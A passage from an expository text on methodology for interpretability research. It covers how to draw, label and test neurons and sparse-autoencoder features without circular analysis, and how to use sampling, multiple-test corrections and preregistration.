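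Anthropic's raters in 2022 did not know which neurons came from the modified models, so they could not favour those models. Even with this blinding, they could still see a theme in a list that had none.

### Circular analysis

In circular analysis, researchers use some data to decide what to test and then run the test on the same data. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this in 2009, and many now call it "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers record how fast a group of brain cells fires before and after some manipulation, and find no overall change. They notice that some cells sped up and others slowed down, so they split the group by how active each cell was at the start. Now they find a significant increase among the cells that started out quiet. But firing rates fluctuate, and a cell with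 an unusually low first reading will tend to give a higher second one even if the manipulation did nothing.

Labelling a neuron is circular in the same way if the exemplars that suggested the label also count as evidence for it.

Honest researchers can cherry-pick without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. Someone who spends weeks browsing SAE features is in much the same position.

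*Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, mentions two ways to avoid biased selection. Researchers can choose brain regions using a separate dataset, or they can analyse the whole brain, as this study did. The regions with the largest rises in activity were almost absent from the networks it found, so analysing only those regions would have given very different results. For neurons, the equivalents are to choose units and labels with one set of texts and test them on another, or to analyse every unit.

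### How many units to draw

To estimate a base rate, a team needs about

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

randomly drawn units, where p is the share it expects to find, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a base rate of 35 percent and a margin of 5 points, n is about 350. A margin of 3 points takes about 970. If the layer is small, the team can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of units in the layer, so 315 are enough for a layer of 3,072. Comparing two models takes more, about 700 units from each for a margin of 5 points on the difference.

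In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants named what an SAE feature responded to from five images, then scored ten images patch by patch. Two features took them 25 minutes on average, so the study stopped at two. At that speed, one person would need about 73 hours for 350 features.

Judgements about the same unit tend to agree, so extra ratings add much less information than new units would. Two raters who each judge 60 texts for each of 350 units produce 42,000 judgements, and treating those as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error from 5 points to about half a point. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this mistake in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36 percent.

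### Random draws from a selected pool

A paper can describe its units as randomly drawn even though they came from a pool that had already been heavily selected. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether neurons would fire on passages of text, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers drew the 30 neurons at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is good evidence about those 60 but little evidence about the rest.

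*ScopeSAE* (2026) compares methods by scoring 100 features from each, drawn at random from those that passed filters on how strongly and how widely they activate. Suppose half of one SAE's features pass such filters and only a tenth of another's do. The two could get the same average score, and a reader would not learn that the second SAE is mostly unusable. The choice of text also acts as a filter, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, so teams should choose the text in advance and report how many units each step removed.

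A random sample is also useful for comparison with a selected one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) labelled the 100 most important features and 100 random features in an SAE for each of eight language models. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened without it. One language model wrote the labels, and another used them to predict which texts activated each feature. The score was the chance that an activating text would rank above a non-activating one, so guessing would give 0.5.

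In seven of the eight models, the labels of important features predicted worse than the labels of random ones. Important features averaged 0.63 and random ones 0.79. In GPT-2, the important features scored 0.47, no better than guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, the important features still did worse in six of the eight. Delisle and Tan trace much of the problem to a single direction that dominates the activations in many of these models. Each training run represents that direction with a different, fairly arbitrary set of features, and those features rank as the most important. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not reappear in another run.

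Selection made the labels for these features look worse than labels typically are, and nobody had picked the features for looking clean. Without the random sample, a reader might have concluded that GPT-2's features could not be labelled.

### From weak hypotheses to strong ones

A random draw doesn't help much if the claim about each unit is too vague to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim in four versions, using the idea that networks depend on neurons selective for a particular feature:

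| Strength | Hypothesis (shortened) | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nobody can say what would refute "foundation" |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, feature-selective neurons should exist | It could fail, but chance might produce some anyway |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names a cause and an experiment |
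| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on directions across neurons, removing those should do more damage | It sets two explanations against each other |

Researchers can strengthen claims about a single neuron in the same way. "This neuron is about transport" is a very weak claim. "This neuron fires on some texts about late trains" could be shown false, but a list of examples is enough to support it. A better claim is that the neuron fires on at least 80 percent of new texts about late vehicles and at most 20 percent of texts about punctual ones. A strong claim would add that removing the neuron harms the model's predictions on texts about late vehicles more than removing a random direction does.

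A correct label can fail the strong version if other neurons compensate for the missing one, so the strong version is not always the fairest test. Leavitt and Morcos also rate existence claims as weak only where there is no good prior evidence against them, so that rating need not apply to work like the curve detector study.

### Near misses

A label that is too broad will usually pass a test on random inactive texts, so the test needs inactive texts that nearly fit the label. Delisle and Tan included texts on which the labeled feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction fired. This lowered the average score for the randomly drawn features from 0.79 to 0.68, which cut the labels' advantage over guessing by more than a third.

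Near misses can also help when writing the label. Bouanani and colleagues showed a language model nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine similar images that don't, and asked what only the activating ones contained. Across 200 units with three labels each, the number of different labels rose from 390 to 529, which suggests that fewer were generic. With the largest labelling model, the labels' correlation with the units' activations rose by more than 18 percent. But the 200 units had the highest average activation, so typical units may benefit less.

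The choice of near misses can cause errors. Bouanani and colleagues also tried a method that mathematically removes whatever the activating images share with the near misses, then matches what remains to a label. One unit responded to elephants, and its near misses showed other animals in the same habitat. The method removed too much of the animal content and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant.

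### Crowd ratings beyond the top examples

Having people check a label across a unit's whole activation range is expensive. For one image neuron and one label, paying three people to check every image in the dataset would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations*, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a cheaper method. Raters see an image and decide whether it contains the labelled concept, and the researchers calculate how well those answers correlate with the neuron's activations.

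If they drew images uniformly, they would mostly get images that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. They therefore use an image-and-text model to guess where the concept appears, and draw more often the images that should matter most to the correlation. To keep the estimate fair, they then weight each image by

weight = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the chance of drawing image x uniformly and q(x) is the chance of drawing it under the new scheme. An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn counts for one twentieth as much.

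The other problem is careless ratings. A preliminary version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) estimated that raters got 13 percent of their answers wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 contain lizards, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

The researchers use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings. In the preliminary version, they could start from a 1 percent chance that any image contains the concept, such as a lizard. If two of three raters answer yes, the image counts as a lizard by majority vote, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only about 6 percent. If all three answer yes, the probability is about 75 percent.

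According to the CVPR paper, the sampling scheme cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and combining ratings cuts the number of raters per image by a factor of about 3, so the total cost falls by a factor of about 40. The preliminary version gave the total reduction as a factor of 150. Even a 40-fold reduction makes it practical to test labels for a reasonably large random sample.

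### Labels tested on new images

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested neuron labels on images that had not been used to produce them. They proposed labels for a layer of 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, a program compared images that activated it strongly with images that barely did, then searched about 2 million Wikipedia categories for the description that best separated the two groups.

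They then collected up to 200 images for each label from Google Images and set a fifth of them aside. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the remaining images activated the neuron to at least 80 percent of its maximum. They called both cutoffs ad hoc.

Twenty labels passed. Neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", activated strongly on 89 percent of the new images. Neuron 58, labelled "plank, casserole", did so on fewer than 4 percent, although its label had separated the original images almost perfectly. Every neuron that fired at all had a label that separated the original images at least 96 percent correctly. A team that tested labels only on the original images would have published dozens that looked excellent but fail on new images.

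Dalal and colleagues tested the 20 confirmed labels on the images they had set aside. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the images by activation and checks whether those that fit the label rank higher than the others. Nineteen labels passed at the usual 5 percent significance level.

When researchers run 20 tests at that level and none of the labels is any good, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false success. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, lowers the limit to 0.0025, and 17 of the labels pass. Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects fewer good labels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with

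0.05 / (m − k + 1)

stopping at the first failure. Seventeen of the p-values are tiny and pass easily. The last three are:

| Neuron and label | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, "footboard, chain" | 0.0049 | 0.0167 | Pass |
| 18, "slope" | 0.0209 | 0.025 | Pass |
| 0, "building" | 0.0995 | 0.05 | Fail |

So Holm's method keeps all 19. Correcting for 20 tests is enough, even though the team started with 64 neurons, because the images in this test did not influence which labels the team tested.

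A label can have a tiny p-value and still be inaccurate. Neuron 43 was labeled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road. Almost all the images of central reservations activated it strongly, but so did 85 percent of the images collected for other labels. The test shows only that the neuron fires more for central reservations than for other things, and the rule for confirming labels didn't use the other images at all.

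### Fixing the rules in advance

Dalal and colleagues could have chosen different cutoffs after seeing how many labels passed. Preregistration prevents this, or at least makes it visible, because researchers record their hypotheses, tests and decision rules before they examine the data.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before trying to explain all of a small network that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to match the network's outputs and weights within set limits. It also had to predict the effects of altering and of removing components, with correlations above 0.99. McCann argues that a claim that misses a threshold has failed in a specific way, and that nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

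McCann reports that the explanation missed the threshold for outputs, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three thresholds, but McCann says those passes mean very little. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so they were bound to match. For the effects of components, McCann's original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, and the replacement method's predictions equal the measured effects almost by definition. McCann also applied the explanation to other networks trained on the same task, where the tests could fail, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

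Chen's study of automated scores, which found that rules could beat language models without reading the labels, is a more detailed example. Chen wrote down what each possible result would mean before running most of the main analyses. One question was whether a giveaway in the test texts had changed how features ranked. Chen would conclude that it had if scores on those texts correlated more strongly with the giveaway than with scores on clean texts, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The correlations were 0.51 with the giveaway and 0.73 with the clean scores, so Chen's verdict was "ranking harm not shown".

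Another test compared two models as simulators of neuron activations. After a pilot with 40 neurons, Chen planned a run on 400, wrote out three possible outcomes in advance, and ruled out dropping neurons or changing the scoring scale. The 400 included the 40 from the pilot, which might have made the result partly circular, but the result held when Chen excluded them.

Chen added the outcomes to the plans without changing the rules, and included results that contradicted the predictions and a planned analysis that was never run. The paper lists its departures from the plan and its unplanned analyses, and labels results "post hoc" wherever they appear, including in the abstract. One post hoc result is that a rule based only on the order of the texts scores higher than GPT-4's simulations. Readers can therefore tell which results came from planned tests that could have contradicted Chen's expectations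 and which came from exploring the data.

Chen used Holm's method to correct some of the p-values for multiple tests, but left most uncorrected. Chen planned to release the preregistrations when the paper was published, so readers of the October 2026 preprint could not check that the preregistrations came before the results. When Chen tested the ranking rule on artificial data, it detected harm only once the giveaway made up about 60 percent of the scores, so the verdict does not rule out smaller effects.

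Chen preregistered tests of scoring methods. No published study seems to have preregistered neuron labels themselves, along with what would refute each one, though such a study would be easy to miss.

### A labelling study from start to finish

Suppose that a team wants to know how many of the 3,072 neurons in one layer of a language model have a clear meaning. It could proceed as follows:

1. **File the plan.** The team names the layer, the collection of text, the pass marks and the correction for multiple tests. It also decides how to count neurons that never fire. A public registry dates the document.
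2. **Draw the neurons.** A published script draws 350 neurons using a seed that nobody could know when the team filed the plan, such as the next national lottery numbers. A seed that the team picks privately is not enough. If the true share is 35 percent, a team that tries 20 seeds and keeps the best will get about 40 percent on average.
3. **Split the text.** Half the documents are for labelling, and the team locks the other half away. It splits by document because sentences from the same article share topics and phrases.
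4. **Add decoys.** The team mixes in 150 lists of top texts for random directions in the same layer, since people found patterns in most such lists in the BERT study.
5. **Label blind.** Two raters work separately, without knowing which lists are decoys. They see strong and moderate activations as well as near misses, and they may answer "no label". A coin toss decides whose answer goes on to the test, and the other answer shows how much raters disagree.
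6. **Write down what would refute each label.** For "late public transport", the neuron must fire on at least 24 of 30 new texts about late vehicles and at most 6 of 30 near misses, such as punctual trams and late plumbers. The label must also fit at least 24 of 30 new texts that activate the neuron.
7. **Test.** Someone who has not seen the activations picks the texts for each label from the locked half. Only then does the team run them through the model.
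8. **Report every neuron.** The team publishes all 500 lists, with their labels and results.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | 350 neurons | 150 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 14 | 0 |
| No label | 94 | 45 |
| Label refuted | 132 | 96 |
| Label survived | 110 | 9 |

Raters labelled 69 percent of the neurons and 70 percent of the decoys, so whether something got a label didn't distinguish neurons from decoys. The tests did, with 31 percent of neurons and 6 percent of decoys passing. About 27 percent of the neurons have a clear meaning if such neurons always pass and the rest pass as often as decoys. The share could be higher, because the decoys are random directions and some of them may mean something.

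The pass marks are better suited to an estimate for the whole layer than to a claim about one neuron. A neuron that fires on only 60 percent of the texts that fit its label has a 1.7 percent chance of firing on at least 24 of 30. Among 242 such labels, about four would pass this part of the test by luck. A team that wants to be confident in every surviving label could use the Bonferroni correction, which raises the pass mark to 28 of 30. But that would also reject more than half of the labels whose neurons fire on 90 percent of fitting texts, so the team would need to test each label on more texts.

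A label that passes these checks describes only when a neuron fires. Claims about what training created or what the network uses need separate planned tests.

### Objections

Preregistration restricts only what researchers can present as a planned test, though some worry that it stifles exploration. Many useful discoveries did come from browsing, and nobody could have preregistered the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, because nobody expected them. But the team in the study above can still browse half of the text freely and publish any surprise as a hypothesis. Chen discovered by accident, while copying another team's sampling code, that some test texts had already been shown to the labelling model, and reported this as unplanned. Preregistration does take time and keep some data off limits, so a short project that offers its labels as first guesses can reasonably skip it.

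Another complaint is that random draws waste effort on dull units. Stratified sampling meets much of it. The team divides the units into groups, draws more heavily from the interesting groups and then weights each group by its true size:

estimated share = Σ W_g × p_g

where W_g is group g's share of the layer and p_g is the share of its sampled units that are clear. Suppose that the team draws 150 neurons from the tenth of the layer with the highest automated scores and 200 from the rest. If 80 percent of the high scorers and 30 percent of the others are clear, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35 percent. The margin of error grows from 5 points to about 5.8, but the team gets to study 150 high-scoring neurons instead of about 35. It must remember the weights, because the unweighted share of clear neurons in this sample is 51 percent.

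*From Input to Output* (2026) uses a small stratified sample to check an automated score. The researchers chose 40 SAE features from different layers, with low, middle and high scores. Two experienced raters judged how plausible each interpretation was, without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. One rater agreed with the automated system about whether the interpretation passed in 38 of the 40 cases, and the other in 37. Including low-scoring features made this a fairer check than sampling only the best ones. But the raters could still have found a wrong interpretation plausible.

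Preregistration cannot fix a bad measure. If a team preregistered a rule to accept only labels with a balanced accuracy above 0.9 in detection, the overly broad label "public transport" would still pass.

Chen's small model was trained on the flawed test texts. Under the preregistered rule, it would count as having learned a shortcut only if it kept at least half its score when given a blank label. It kept 12 percent, so the verdict was that the shortcut had not been shown. But the score may have dropped simply because the model had never seen a blank label in training. The comparison with an identical model trained without labels is much better evidence that the texts gave the answers away.

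Researchers can catch some bad measures before they file a plan by putting them through the missing labels and extra labels tests.
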